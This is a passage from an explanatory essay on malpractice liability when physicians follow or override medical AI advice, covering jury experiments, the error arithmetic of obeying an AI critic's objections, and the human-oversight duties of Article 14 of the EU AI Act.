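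Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment with American adults. German courts rely mainly on court-appointed medical experts, who may judge differently, so Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In the experiment's scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer suffers harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

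| Dose the physician gave | Dose the AI recommended | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, presumably by mistake.) The table groups the results by the dose the patient received, which separates the effect of contradicting the AI from that of departing from standard care. In all six comparisons, the same dose was rated less reasonable when the AI had recommended the other one, and four of the differences were significant. German physicians were hardest on a colleague who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice. The differences are small, though, and every average is on the "reasonable" side of the scale.

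### How an objection becomes an instruction

Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting the AI's recommendation did not look significantly less reasonable than rejecting it in any of the three groups, and sometimes looked more reasonable. They present this as good news for AI in medicine, because physicians who follow its advice face little legal risk. But it is a problem for challenge designs, because a physician who cared only about blame would always give way to the AI, and she would treat an objection meant to make her think as an order. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a similar concern, that several biases are "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI".

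The hypothetical critic from an earlier section, which objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, shows the harm this could do. If there are only two possible diagnoses and a physician who is wrong 10% of the time obeys every objection, she corrects 80 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and makes 90 new ones. Obeying every objection reduces errors only when more than half of the objections are right. A physician who is wrong 2% of the time would correct 16 mistakes and make 98 new ones, raising her error rate from 2% to about 10%. Because a devil's advocate objects to every diagnosis, a physician who always obeyed it would reverse all of hers.

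In practice, the clinician would more often order a scan than change the diagnosis. The scan protects her, but it exposes the patient to delay and radiation, and someone has to pay for it.

The people who choose the critic's settings have a similar incentive. A company that sells a critic loses little from a false alarm but could be sued over a fault the critic misses. If the critic did object, the company can argue that the physician knew of the danger. The company therefore has a reason to make the critic object often, even though frequent objections lead to alert fatigue. Giving jurors the false-alarm rate would weaken the company's argument, and a hospital could insist on keeping the figures needed to show it. A juror who knows that six in seven objections are mistaken may accept that a careful physician overrides most of them.

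### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with overreliance explicitly. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess borrowers and much medical software. Their makers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

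- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a particular design. A recommendation with an explanation and an override button could comply, and so could a critic or evaluative support. The article is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

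The clause on automation bias can be read more or less strictly. A company might claim to meet it with a training slide or a notice that the system makes mistakes, although the evidence suggests that general warnings do little to help people spot wrong recommendations. But the article also requires oversight to be effective. On that stricter reading, a company would need to test whether users catch the system's errors, which it could do with the reliance measures used in laboratory experiments.

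An amendment in force since July 2026 gives companies more time to prepare by postponing the law's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to the main list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. The second applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which probably includes the hospital's diagnostic system. Each country's liability law still determines who pays when a physician overrides a correct objection.

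### Stating reasons

A challenge can also make a physician more responsible for her diagnosis, in the sense that she has thought it through and can defend it. If she simply accepts the system's diagnosis of embolism, she is legally answerable for a decision she hardly made. Answering an objection to her own diagnosis makes her consider the evidence against it, and she can later explain why she rejected the objection.

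Jurors may be less likely to blame a radiologist who reads a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% found him at fault, compared with 53% when he had looked both before and after. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the 2025 experiment who sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms that both experiments used the same invented case. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that two readings look like deliberate professional judgement, while a single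 one may look like passive deference to the machine.

The second explanation doesn't fit well, because this radiologist had contradicted the AI. Perhaps jurors thought that a radiologist who reads a scan only after the AI isn't taking enough care, whatever he concludes. The second reading didn't help the patient, so the experiment shows that cognitive forcing can protect a radiologist's reputation, but it doesn't show that cognitive forcing prevents mistakes. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

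Written reasons could do more than a second look, because an expert witness can check them. Suppose the critic points out the difference between the man's arms, and the physician writes that an earlier scan shows an old narrowing of the artery to his left arm. If she is wrong, a court can still see that she took the warning seriously and had a sensible answer. The hospital can also use her note to improve the critic. But ONCOCIN's users hated having to justify every override, and busy people will often type anything that lets them get past a required box. If the physician could just choose "clinical judgement" from a menu, the hospital would have a record of the warning but not of her reasoning. Asking for a sentence only when the critic has a specific, serious objection would produce fewer reasons, but a larger share of them would be useful.
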